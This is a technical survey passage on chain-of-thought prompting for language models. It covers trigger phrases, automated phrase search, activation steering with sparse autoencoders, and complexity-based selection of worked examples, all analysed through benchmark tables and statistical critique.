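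PaLM 2-L was also extremely sensitive to small changes in wording. "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored 49.4%. The second score is 22 points below that of "Let's think step by step", which means nearly the same thing. Such a gap would be hard to predict from the meaning, so the only way to choose a phrase for a model like this is to test it.

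Wording mattered less for text-bison, which did fairly well with no phrase at all. Two of the four searches on that model failed to beat "Let's think step by step". One produced a phrase that tied with it, and the other produced one that scored lower, at 62.7%. The best phrase scored 68.5%, but it was also in a different position in the prompt, so its four-point lead may not be due to the wording alone.

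A phrase found by searching on a small sample can also fit those particular questions by chance. In one of the text-bison searches, a chatty paragraph that begins "I'm always down for solving a math word problem together" scored 70.1% on the training sample, but the best phrase from that pair of models scored only 64.4% on the test questions. For each pair, Yang and colleagues reported the phrase that did best on the test set, so the published scores are slightly too high.

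"Large Language Models as Optimizers" reports a search for a separate phrase for each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. With PaLM 2-L, the phrases found beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 5 points on 19 tasks. However, many of them aren't really triggers, because they add information about the task, which a trigger phrase doesn't. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, the best text-bison phrase in one search explained how such jokes work and gave three examples, including "The Polite" for The Police.

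### Whether the winning phrases carry over

Phrases that Yang and colleagues found using GSM8K also worked better than ordinary ones on MultiArith and AQuA, so their advantage extended to similar problems for the same model.

These phrases carry over less well to other models. The phrase from Zhou and colleagues slightly improved text-davinci-002's performance, but it was 13 points worse than "Let's think step by step" on PaLM 2-L and about one point better on text-bison.

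The search itself doesn't always work either. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated it with five other models and compared the resulting phrases with "Let's think step by step" on GSM8K.

| Model | Step-by-step phrase | Found phrase | Wording of the found phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3 | 29.8 | The correlation is present |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 32.1 | Using the provided information, we can find the solution |
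| Llama 2 13B | 32.8 | 31.2 | Let's think about |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.4 | 28.0 | The correlation is present |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3 | 76.9 | A long sentence announcing a "methodology" |

The phrase found by search scored lower on three of the five models, and by 11 points on the largest Llama. "The correlation is present" raised the smallest Llama's score by more than 5 points, though it has no obvious connection with grade-school arithmetic. Gemini Pro's phrase, as printed, introduces a rigorous method for solving the problem but ends at a colon without giving one. "Let's think step by step" seems a decent default, and a searched phrase seems risky to use without first testing it on the intended model.

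### Longer instructions and newer models

One can write an instruction to prevent particular mistakes instead of searching blindly. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* did this for the three kinds of error it reports for Zero-shot-CoT. Its longer instruction asks the model to first understand the problem, pick out the relevant variables and their values, and make a complete plan. The model should then carry out the plan, work out intermediate values with attention to correct calculation and common sense, and show the answer. Picking out the variables should reduce misread questions, making a plan should reduce missing steps, and the request for attention should reduce arithmetic errors.

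Adding the Plan-and-Solve instruction made almost no difference on the reasoning models of 2025. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) tested it on four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The baseline prompt was "Please reason step by step", with a request to put the answer in a box, and the other prompt added the instruction to this. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with unusual numbers, and MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. A question counted as solved if at least one of five attempts was right.

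| Model | GSM-Hard, plain | GSM-Hard, Plan-and-Solve | MATH-500, plain | MATH-500, Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.9 | 65.4 | 90.2 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.4 | 71.5 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.9 | 72.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.1 | 71.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The models also wrote about the same amount with both prompts. These results are only moderately strong evidence that the wording no longer matters, because five attempts per question can hide a difference in reliability and MATH-500 leaves hardly any room for improvement. The gain of about one point on GSM-Hard for the three larger models might be real, but it is small.

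Wording did affect the length of the output. When Struppek and colleagues added two sentences telling Qwen3 14B to use only the facts in the question, its average output on MATH-500 fell from 4,931 tokens to 4,246, with practically the same accuracy. Rewriting the question had a larger effect. When GPT-5 mini first condensed each problem into a numbered list of facts, Qwen3 14B's average output fell to 2,437 tokens, and it solved 98.6% of the problems.

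Neither this test nor *Revisiting OPRO* searched for the best phrase for a reasoning model, so some odd sentence might still add a few points. But there is good reason not to expect much, given what a trigger phrase changes.

### Why writing the steps helps

A trigger phrase makes the model write steps, and the steps make the answer more accurate. These effects need separate explanations, and the second is easier to explain.

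Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, but it needs the output of the layer below. A model with 32 layers can therefore do at most 32 sequential steps in one pass. Adding tokens to the prompt increases the amount of work in each step but not the number of steps.

Some problems take many steps, each depending on the one before. Suppose three people swap presents 100 times and the question is who ends up with the book. If the model has to answer immediately, it must work through all 100 swaps in one pass. If it writes down who holds what after every swap, each pass only has to handle one swap. The written token takes a result from the top layer back to the bottom one, where the next pass can build on it.

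Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) formalized this argument in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that break down into a few rounds of parallel work if it answers immediately. If it writes $T$ steps first, it can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can solve.

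This also explains why Wei and colleagues found earlier that their model did no better when it wrote a row of dots before its answer. The dots give the model more passes, but they are the same whatever it has worked out, so later passes can't get any results from them.

The theorem shows only what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters, which a trained model may not have. GPT-J, for instance, wrote 25 empty numbered steps.

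### The first token

The results for PaLM 2-L are a clue to how a few words can get a model to write steps that it would otherwise skip. When Yang and colleagues used that model both to write the phrases and to answer the questions, "The answer is" scored 33.3% on the training sample, about the same as no phrase, while "Here you go:" scored 61.3% and "Let's do it:" scored 75.1%. Neither of the higher-scoring phrases mentions steps or reasoning, but both are the sort of thing people write before a full solution. People write "The answer is" right before a number, and they don't write "Abrakadabra!" before a solution or a number.

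According to this explanation, the phrase matters because it affects how the response begins. If the first token is a number, the model has started giving its answer before doing any reasoning, and reasoning that comes afterward is too late to help.

Wang and Zhou (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*. They gave the model only the question. Greedy decoding starts with the most probable first token, which often leads straight to an answer. They started instead from the second most probable token, the third and so on, and let the model continue normally from each. Some of these continuations were chains of thought. The model could already produce the reasoning without being prompted for it, but greedy decoding missed it by choosing a different first token.

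### Switching on written reasoning from inside

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought*, asked whether a chain-of-thought prompt is the only trigger for step-by-step reasoning or one of several. They changed the model's internal state at the first token and left the prompt unchanged.

At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers called activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to convert the list into a much longer one, in which almost every entry is zero, and then to convert it back. The entries of the longer list, called features, are often easier to interpret. He et al. used existing autoencoders for Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemma models, and trained their own for Qwen3.

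To find features connected with reasoning, they took 1,000 training questions from GSM8K and gave the model each question twice. One prompt asked for the answer without explanations and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning. At the first generated token, they recorded the strength of every feature in one layer and compared the averages:

$$\Delta_k = \bar{z}_k^{\text{CoT}} - \bar{z}_k^{\text{direct}}.$$

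Here $\bar{z}_k$ is the average strength of feature $k$ under a given prompt. A large difference shows only that a feature correlates with the prompt, so they tested the features with the largest differences one at a time, artificially raising each one's strength while the model answered under the direct prompt. They kept the features that consistently helped.

Raising a feature in this way is called steering. If $a_k$ is the feature's value before the autoencoder sets the small ones to zero, they replaced it with

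$$a_k + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}|a_k|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}|a_k|$ is the feature's typical size and $\alpha$ sets the strength (15 for Llama-3.1-8B). The autoencoder doesn't reproduce the activations perfectly, so they translated both the steered and the unsteered features back and added only the difference to the model's activations. They did this once, at the first generated token, and left the rest of the answer alone.

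These are the GSM8K results, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 (17) | 73.3 (83) | 79.3 (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 (12) | 88.8 (53) | 96.1 (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 (14) | 60.6 (357) | 59.7 (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 (32) | 60.0 (141) | 61.1 (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 (6) | 74.0 (243) | 78.1 (193) |
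| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 (5) | 70.9 (101) | 92.7 (181) |

In experiments by He and colleagues, changing one feature at a single token tripled the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B. Changing randomly chosen features from the same layer had almost no effect, with accuracy averaging 26.1% over ten runs, so the gain isn't just an effect of disturbing the network. When they steered the same feature a few tokens later, accuracy quickly fell back toward the baseline.

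They also looked at the model's most likely first tokens. On a GSM8K problem, the top candidates included "$", "16" and "12" without steering, but the top candidate with steering was "Let". So steering had roughly the same effect as a trigger phrase, and Llama even began with the same word.

He et al. report weaker results in their table than in their summary, which describes a single feature as matching or beating the chain-of-thought prompt. Steering did worse than the prompt on five of the six models, by between 1 and 22 points. It used a single feature only for the two Llama models, and needed five for Qwen3 and ten for Gemma.

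The saving in tokens may also depend on how the chain-of-thought prompt was worded. The prompt for Llama-3.1-8B asked the model to analyze the information, deduce intermediate conclusions and then finalize the answer, in three numbered stages. A plain "Let's think step by step" might well have needed fewer than 234 tokens.

The steered models still wrote out their reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B's output grew from 17 tokens to 83, enough for several lines of arithmetic. The experiment is strong evidence that the prompt isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that a model can do without the written steps. It fits well with the idea that writing the steps improves the answers and the trigger only gets the model to start writing them.

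Other results support this reading. For Llama-3.1-8B, the strength of the feature was practically uncorrelated with whether an answer was right ($r = -0.02$ with the chain-of-thought prompt). Steering added little when the prompt already asked for reasoning, raising Llama-3.3-70B only from 96.1% to 96.5%. The same is probably true of trigger phrases. That would explain why extra wording hardly helped reasoning models, which start writing steps anyway.

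Three other prompts, which asked Llama-3.1-8B to think carefully, explain how it got the answer or solve the problem carefully, activated the same feature at least as much in some cases. They also led to similar accuracy on GSM8K, whereas near-synonyms on PaLM 2-L differed by 22 points. He and colleagues call the link between the feature and the reasoning prompt strong, but the correlation across 200 questions was only 0.14, so this one feature can't be the whole mechanism.

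Steering the feature also helped on a different kind of problem, though the effect was smaller. On a BIG-Bench Hard task about putting three objects in order, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 50.8% to 61.6%, while the chain-of-thought prompt reached 77.2%.

### Steering against an instruction not to reason

The direct prompt for the Qwen3 models limited the answer to one sentence, prohibited reasoning, analysis and intermediate steps, and ended with a control tag that switches off the models' thinking mode. The Qwen3 results therefore test whether steering can override an explicit instruction.

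Intervening at the first token can undo the effect of an instruction not to reason. Qwen3-4B's average output grew from 32 tokens to 141, and its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 60.0%. The smaller Qwen3 model's output grew from 14 tokens to 357, and its accuracy rose from 7.9% to 60.6%. The instruction therefore doesn't remove the ability to reason, and it seems to affect mainly how the answer starts.

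### A probable token limit

The chain-of-thought prompt made all six models do worse on the hard science questions in GPQA Diamond. He and colleagues suggest this is because the questions don't depend much on multi-step reasoning. The output lengths point to a simpler explanation.

| Model | Direct prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt | Tokens with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.7 | 20.7 | 423 ± 98 |
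| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.9 | 19.7 | 495 ± 41 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.7 | 15.6 | 508 ± 18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.8 | 18.8 | 510 ± 12 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.8 | 26.2 | 291 ± 219 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.3 | 24.4 | 404 ± 133 |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%. A model that reasons badly but still picks an option shouldn't score far below that, yet four of the six models did. Qwen3-4B's outputs averaged 510 tokens and hardly varied in length, which suggests that almost all of them were cut off at 512. An output cut off before the final line counts as wrong. The paper doesn't state a token limit, but these numbers are hard to explain without one.

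An additional test in the paper's appendix supports this. It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model R1. This model evidently had more room to write, since it averaged 3,573 tokens per GPQA question. Its accuracy was 34.3% with the direct prompt, 42.9% with the chain-of-thought prompt, and 41.4% with steering. The results aren't directly comparable because the model is different, but they do show that written reasoning can help on GPQA.

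The same limit probably affected the Qwen3 results on GSM8K. With the chain-of-thought prompt, Qwen3-4B used 421 tokens on average and got 61.1% right. When Struppek and colleagues allowed Qwen3 4B up to 32,000 tokens, it used 1,871 on average even for the easy problems in SVAMP, and it solved 98.8% of MATH-500 within five attempts. A model that can do this should not fail four in ten grade-school problems. The prompted model probably often ran out of tokens before it could answer, so the near tie between steering and prompting on Qwen3 is weak evidence about steering.

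## Selecting worked examples with more steps

A trigger phrase gets a model to write steps but doesn't specify their form. Worked examples also show what a solution should look like, so someone has to choose them. Wei and colleagues wrote eight short ones by hand, and most follow-up work reused them. Fu and colleagues suggest choosing the problems whose solutions have the most steps, which they call complexity-based prompting. The prompt still contains eight examples, and the model and scoring are the same as in Few-shot-CoT.

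### The procedure

Fu and colleagues define a reasoning step as one line of a written solution, so a program can count steps by counting line breaks. If the training questions come with written solutions, as in GSM8K, the procedure is as follows.

1. Count the lines in every solution in the training set, leaving out the closing "The answer is".
2. Sort the problems by this count and take the eight with the most lines.
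3. Write each of the eight as a question, the phrase "Let's think step by step", the solution with one step per line, and "The answer is" followed by the answer.
4. Put the eight examples one after another and add the test question at the end, in the same format.
5. Let the model continue the text, and take the number it writes after "The answer is".

The first three steps are done only once because every test question uses the same eight examples. The examples have to come from the training set, since an example made from a test question would include that question's answer. The rule doesn't specify the order of the examples or how to choose between equally long solutions.

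Many datasets have questions and answers but no written solutions. For these, Fu and colleagues write solutions for only the eight longest questions. They used this method for MultiArith and all three of their non-mathematical tasks. The method assumes that a longer question usually needs more steps, which is plausible for word problems but not guaranteed, since a question can also be long because it tells a long story.

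Worked examples can also come from a similar dataset. On MultiArith questions, GSM8K examples with more steps again generally did better than those with fewer, with one exception.

### A selection from six problems

Suppose a pool contains six solved problems and the prompt has room for two.

| Problem | Lines in the solution | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A cafeteria uses 20 of its 23 apples and buys 6 more | 2 | no |
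| Asia buys a $350 dress for $140 and wants to know the discount | 2 | no |
| Faye buys 2 country albums and 3 pop albums with 6 songs each | 3 | no |
| Marissa wants to average 4 miles per hour on a 12-mile trail | 4 | no |
| Bella buys 2/5 more of her marbles, frisbees and cards | 9 | yes |
| Angelo and Melanie plan how many days to study for a test | 9 | yes |

The counts for the apples, the albums and the trail assume one calculation per line. The dress and the study plan are the two examples that Fu and colleagues use to illustrate the difference between a simple solution and a complex one. The dress takes two lines:

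1. Asia saved 350 − 140 = 210 dollars.
2. The discount was 210 / 350 = 0.60, or 60%.

Angelo and Melanie have 2 chapters to study at 3 hours each and 4 worksheets at 1.5 hours each. They want to study no more than 4 hours a day, with a 10-minute break every hour, and each day they also want three 10-minute snack breaks and 30 minutes for lunch. In shortened form, the nine lines are:

1. The chapters take 2 × 3 = 6 hours.
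2. The worksheets take 4 × 1.5 = 6 hours.
3. That makes 12 hours of study, and 12 / 4 = 3 days.
4. The hourly breaks take 12 × 10 = 120 minutes.
5. The snack breaks take 3 × 10 = 30 minutes.
6. With 30 minutes for lunch, the breaks come to 120 + 30 + 30 = 180 minutes, or 3 hours.
7. Study and breaks together take 12 + 3 = 15 hours.
8. At 4 hours a day, that is 15 / 4 = 3.75 days.
9. So they need 4 days.

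With these two examples, the finished prompt looks like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| First example | The study question, "Let's think step by step", the nine lines, "The answer is 4" |
| Second example | The question about Bella, "Let's think step by step", its nine lines, "The answer is 140" |
| Test question | Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. How much does she have left? |

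The test question needs only two steps. The examples can be much harder than the questions they are meant to help with.

Line counts depend partly on layout. Line 6 of the study plan contains a sum and a conversion from minutes to hours, which another writer might have put on two lines. The counts are therefore comparable only if the solutions in a dataset follow roughly the same style.

Counting lines also doesn't check whether a solution is right, and the study plan solution is wrong. It gives an answer of four days but counts snacks and lunch for only one of them. If breaks count toward the daily limit, four days provide 16 hours, but the plan needs 18: 12 for study, 2 for hourly breaks and 4 for snacks and lunches. It would therefore take a fifth day. If breaks don't count, three days are enough.

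Another of the eight GSM8K examples has a similar fault. Sam buys 12 boxes of 30 highlighters and repackages five of the boxes, but the solution counts those five boxes as 30 highlighters instead of 150. It gives a profit of $115, but the correct answer is $95.

So two of the eight examples in this prompt have wrong answers. Longer solutions have more steps where an error can occur, so choosing the longest ones will probably yield more mistakes than choosing at random. The prompt still raised accuracy, which suggests that a model doesn't need flawless examples. But checking eight solutions takes only a few minutes, so there is no good reason to skip it.

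Few people seem to have noticed this. The study plan appears with the same four-day answer in *Corex* (2023), a paper on getting several models to work together; *MAP-Neo* (2024), which presents a bilingual language model; and *KVCOMM* (2025), a paper on making groups of cooperating models run faster.

### Why harder examples might help

Fu and colleagues expect hard examples to help because they contain simpler cases. The solution to the study plan problem multiplies the number of items by the time each one takes, adds totals, converts units, divides and rounds up. Including it in the prompt demonstrates most of what a model needs for a problem that only multiplies and adds. The dress example shows only one subtraction and one percentage calculation.

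If this is the reason, harder examples should help with easy questions as well as hard ones. Fu and colleagues tested this on validation questions, which are set aside from the training data for trying out prompts. They grouped the questions by the number of steps in the reference solution and compared simple and complex prompts on each group.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts. According to the main text, complex examples did about as well as simple ones on hard questions and clearly better on easy ones, for both GSM8K and MathQA. According to the figure caption, simple examples did better on GSM8K questions with up to three steps, and complex examples did better on harder ones. The accounts are closer on MathQA, where neither shows an advantage for simple examples on easy questions. The MathQA result therefore gives some support to the idea that hard examples cover easy cases, but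 the GSM8K result can't be counted as evidence either way.

Another possible explanation is that the model copies the form of the examples. Fu and colleagues found that Codex, one of the two models they tested, wrote longer solutions when its examples were longer. They suggest that this may keep the model from taking shortcuts. Longer solutions might also prevent a mistake that Kojima and colleagues noticed with the short hand-written examples, where the model put several operations on one line and miscalculated. Spreading the same work over more lines leaves less to do on each. The two explanations are compatible. Separating the effect of the number of steps from the effects of other differences between the prompts, such as total length, takes further controls.

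### Results on word problems

Fu and colleagues ran their main tests on OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002. Kojima and colleagues had also used the first. The second is a version of Codex, OpenAI's relative of GPT-3 for writing code. Fu and colleagues compared three sets of eight examples: the hand-written set from Wei and colleagues, a set drawn at random from the training data, and the complex set. All three included the trigger phrase, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of the phrase itself.

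On GSM8K, the complex examples averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 for the hand-written ones and 2.8 for the random ones. The following test scores are the percentage of correct answers with greedy decoding.

| Model | Examples | GSM8K | MultiArith | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Hand-written | 48.1 | 90.8 | 30.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | Random | 49.7 | 89.5 | 34.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | Complex | 55.4 | 94.2 | 36.0 |
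| code-davinci-002 | Hand-written | 61.0 | 95.8 | 29.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | Random | 60.4 | 97.3 | 40.5 |
| code-davinci-002 | Complex | 66.6 | 95.8 | 47.3 |

The complex examples scored highest in five of the six comparisons. The clearest result is on GSM8K, where they beat both random and hand-written examples, which scored about the same. They beat random examples by 5.7 percentage points with one model and 6.2 with the other, or roughly 75 and 80 more correct answers out of 1,319 questions.

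The improvement over the hand-written examples may be smaller than reported. Kojima and colleagues had tested text-davinci-002 with the same eight examples and trigger phrase, and it scored 51.5% on GSM8K instead of 48.1%. Compared with that score, the improvement from complex examples would be 3.9 points instead of 7.3. Small differences in formatting may explain the discrepancy. A comparison within one paper is usually fairer than one between papers, but the 48.1% baseline does seem low.

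### Two effects in one number

Fu and colleagues emphasize the improvements over the hand-written examples, but the complex examples differ from those in two ways. They have more steps, and they come from the dataset (or at least the kind of problem) that the model is then tested on. The hand-written examples don't come from any of the three datasets.

The random examples make it possible to separate these effects, because they come from the right dataset but have no special number of steps. For code-davinci-002 on MathQA, the split is

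$$\underbrace{47.3 - 29.3}_{18.0} = \underbrace{(40.5 - 29.3)}_{11.2} + \underbrace{(47.3 - 40.5)}_{6.8}.$$

Most of the 18-point improvement, which is the largest in the paper, comes from using MathQA problems as examples at all. Choosing the ones with the most steps adds 6.8 points. The same calculation for every pair gives:

| Model | Dataset | From hand-written to random | From random to complex | Total |
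|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | +1.6 | +5.7 | +7.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | −1.3 | +4.7 | +3.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | MathQA | +4.7 | +1.2 | +5.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | GSM8K | −0.6 | +6.2 | +5.6 |
| code-davinci-002 | MultiArith | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| code-davinci-002 | MathQA | +11.2 | +6.8 | +18.0 |

The average improvement over the hand-written examples is 6.7 points. Selecting for complexity accounts for a little under 4 of those, still a useful gain for a rule that takes a few lines of code.

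The source of the examples matters most on MathQA, probably because its questions are of a different kind from the hand-written examples, which are simple everyday stories much like the questions in GSM8K and MultiArith. Examples from MathQA itself show the model the kind of problem it has to solve. Someone with a new type of problem should therefore probably find examples of that type before considering how many steps they have.

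The split is approximate because the score depends on which eight examples are drawn at random, and the paper gives one score for each random set without showing how much scores vary between draws. A difference as small as the 1.2 points on MathQA could easily disappear with another draw.

Random examples beat complex ones in only one case, code-davinci-002 on MultiArith, by 97.3% to 95.8%. That is a difference of nine questions out of 600 on a dataset the model had nearly solved. This case also doesn't directly test selection by number of steps, because the complex examples for MultiArith were chosen by question length. Only GSM8K and MathQA had written solutions whose steps could be counted, and on both datasets complex examples beat random ones with both models.

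### With a majority vote

Fu and colleagues repeated the tests with self-consistency, taking the most common answer from 50 sampled solutions.

| Model | Examples | GSM8K | MultiArith | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Hand-written | 64.0 | 98.2 | 43.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | Random | 62.0 | 95.2 | 48.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | Complex | 71.5 | 97.3 | 49.5 |
| code-davinci-002 | Hand-written | 74.6 | 99.7 | 55.0 |
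| code-davinci-002 | Random | 77.3 | 99.3 | 58.2 |
| code-davinci-002 | Complex | 82.6 | 99.7 | 58.6 |

On GSM8K, complex examples still beat random ones when answers are chosen by vote, by 9.5 points with text-davinci-002 and by 5.3 with code-davinci-002. This suggests that voting and choosing complex examples fix partly different mistakes.

On MathQA, the lead of complex examples over random ones falls to 1.0 and 0.4 points, and their 18-point improvement over hand-written examples shrinks to 3.6. With 50 samples per question, choosing examples with long solutions would have gained almost nothing on this dataset. On MultiArith, the hand-written examples did slightly better than the complex ones with text-davinci-002 and equally well with code-davinci-002.

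Fu and colleagues also tried counting votes from only the longest sampled solutions, which raised accuracy by up to 1.4 points. Even without this restriction, code-davinci-002 scored 82.6% on GSM8K, slightly above the previous best of 82.3%. That earlier method trains an extra model to check solutions, while complexity-based prompting needs no training.

The model also contributed to the paper's record scores. With the old hand-written examples and greedy decoding, code-davinci-002 already scored 61.0% on GSM8K, higher than PaLM 540B (58.1%) and Minerva (58.8%), a Google model the same size as PaLM with extra training on mathematical text.

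### Beyond arithmetic

Fu and colleagues also ran three tests that did not involve word problems: StrategyQA, Date Understanding and Penguins, which asks about a group of penguins, for instance whether one is older than two others. They again took the longest questions as examples and wrote the solutions themselves. Using greedy decoding, they compared these examples with hand-written ones from earlier work and with simple ones, but not with a random set.

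| Model | Examples | StrategyQA | Date Understanding | Penguins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Hand-written | 66.9 | 82.8 | 76.7 |
| text-davinci-002 | Simple | 71.1 | 76.4 | 61.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | Complex | 77.0 | 82.4 | 79.5 |
| code-davinci-002 | Hand-written | 73.1 | 86.0 | 78.1 |
| code-davinci-002 | Simple | 74.4 | 83.2 | 69.8 |
| code-davinci-002 | Complex | 73.9 | 86.8 | 80.8 |

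The only large improvement over the hand-written examples was on StrategyQA, where text-davinci-002 scored 10.1 points higher with complex examples, or about 80 more correct answers out of 800. Simple examples also beat the hand-written ones there, by 4.2 points. With code-davinci-002, complex examples scored 0.8 points above the hand-written ones on the same task but 0.5 below the simple ones.

The other differences from the hand-written examples are tiny. Penguins has only 146 test questions, so the gains of 2.8 and 2.7 points are four questions each. On Date Understanding, which has 250, text-davinci-002 answered one fewer question correctly and code-davinci-002 answered two more. The paper lists the code-davinci-002 result as an improvement of 3.6 points, but that is relative to the simple examples. The gain over the hand-written ones is 0.8 points.

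On Penguins, complex examples beat simple ones by 18.5 points with text-davinci-002 and 11.0 points with code-davinci-002. These gaps are weaker support for the method than their size suggests, because the simple examples did so poorly. With text-davinci-002, they scored nearly 16 points below the hand-written set. Very simple examples evidently hurt performance on this task, while the most complex ones were barely better than a reasonable hand-written set.

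These results support a weaker rule than the GSM8K results do. Outside arithmetic, avoiding trivially easy examples is worthwhile, but there is little evidence that choosing the longest questions helps much more. Without a randomly chosen set for comparison, we also can't tell how much of the StrategyQA improvement came simply from using StrategyQA questions as examples.

### Small models

Fu and colleagues found no real benefit from worked examples with more steps in two smaller models, OpenAI's text-curie-001, which they list at 6.7 billion parameters, and Google's open model Flan-T5 11B.

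| Model and dataset | Hand-written | Random | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001, MultiArith | 3.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Flan-T5 11B, MultiArith | 51.5 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Flan-T5 11B, GSM8K | 19.5 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

They conclude that complexity-based prompting, like chain-of-thought prompting in general, works only in models above a certain size. The results for text-curie-001 add little, because neither the trigger phrase nor worked examples had helped this model in tests by Kojima and colleagues, and the choice of examples can't help a model that can't solve the problems with any prompt.

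Flan-T5 is more informative because it solved about half of the MultiArith problems, so it had enough ability to benefit from better examples, but it didn't. On GSM8K, it scored 1.5 points higher with complex examples than with hand-written ones, but random examples gave the same gain. So being able to solve some problems step by step isn't enough for a model to benefit from complex examples. But results from two small models, which were also trained differently from the larger ones, can't show where the benefit begins or whether size is the cause.

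Newer models have long since replaced all four of these. Ariel and colleagues found that much smaller models than the two in the main tests now solve most GSM8K problems with only a trigger phrase, which leaves little room for a gain like the 6 points that complex examples added in 2022. It is no longer clear that worked examples help newer models at all, and *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) is subtitled "Zero-shot Can Be Stronger than Few-shot".

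## Testing whether more steps are what helps

Choosing worked examples with nine steps instead of random ones added about 6 points on GSM8K. But examples with more steps also make the prompt longer and come from harder problems, and either difference could explain the improvement. Fu and colleagues tried to rule out some alternative explanations with controls, comparisons that keep one factor fixed while another changes.

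### Three controls

The experiment compared the prompt with the most steps against three others, using 200 validation questions from each of two datasets. Scores are percent correct.

| Control | Dataset | Comparison prompt | Most steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same total number of steps | GSM8K | 24 examples of 3 steps: 51.0 | 8 examples of 9 steps: 58.5 | +7.5 |
| | MathQA | 19 examples of 2.3 steps: 37.5 | 8 examples of 5.6 steps: 42.5 | +5.0 |
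| Longest text | GSM8K | 12,600 characters, 59 steps: 57.0 | 8,400 characters, 72 steps: 58.5 | +1.5 |
| | MathQA | 7,600 characters, 32 steps: 31.0 | 4,900 characters, 45 steps: 42.5 | +11.5 |
| Same steps, shorter lines | GSM8K | 36 characters per step: 51.0 | 74 characters per step: 58.5 | +7.5 |
| | MathQA | 37 characters per step: 30.5 | 52 characters per step: 42.5 | +12.0 |

A prompt with twenty-four short solutions contains as many steps as a prompt with eight long ones, but it scored lower on both datasets. So steps seem to help more when they belong to the same solution.

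On GSM8K, prompts with the longest examples scored almost as well as those with the most steps. But the longest examples also averaged more than seven steps each, so the two prompts were too similar to separate the effect of length from that of step count. The MathQA results are better evidence that length alone isn't what helps. There, the longest examples had only four steps each and did much worse than those with the most steps, despite having over 50% more text.

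Step count alone can't easily explain the result for shorter lines. Both prompts had the same number of steps, yet halving the length of the lines on GSM8K lowered accuracy as much as cutting the steps per example from nine to three. Fu and colleagues conclude that the number of steps per example matters most, given steps of moderate length. It seems at least as accurate to say that the examples need plenty of written-out reasoning for each problem, and that line breaks are a convenient but rough measure of it.

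None of these controls keeps the problems the same. A nine-step example is still a harder problem than a three-step one, so difficulty could still explain the improvement.

### What 200 questions can show

A score on 200 questions is only an estimate. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.585 \times 0.415}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 points for a score of 58.5%. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so by the usual standard a difference has to reach roughly 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 11.5 and 12.0 points on MathQA pass, but none of the three GSM8K differences does. The 1.5-point difference is just three questions.

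This standard is too strict, because both prompts were tested on the same questions. The significance of a difference therefore depends on how many questions only one of the two prompts got right. A difference of 7.5 points means that the better prompt got 15 more of the 200 questions right. That would be statistically significant if there were no more than 58 questions that only one prompt got right, but Fu and colleagues don't report that number. The two 7.5-point differences are therefore borderline.

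Formatting can matter nearly as much. In the same paper, replacing "Q:" with "Question:" raised the GSM8K validation score from 54.0% to 58.0%. Fu and colleagues also tested four ways of separating the steps, in both long and short worked examples.

| Separator | GSM8K, many steps | GSM8K, few steps | MathQA, many steps | MathQA, few steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | 58.5 | 43.0 | 42.5 | 34.0 |
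| Period | 54.5 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 34.5 |
| "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on | 52.0 | 42.0 | 36.0 | 33.5 |
| Semicolon | 54.0 | 41.0 | 39.5 | 37.0 |

Examples with many steps did better in all eight comparisons. The difference was at least 10 points in all four GSM8K comparisons and less than 10 points in every MathQA comparison. The eight results are not independent, because the comparisons on each dataset use the same 200 questions.

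On GSM8K with line breaks, complex examples beat the simplest ones by 15.5 points, but they beat random examples by only 6.0. Random examples scored 52.5% on the same questions, and the simplest scored 9.5 points below that.

### Question length as a substitute

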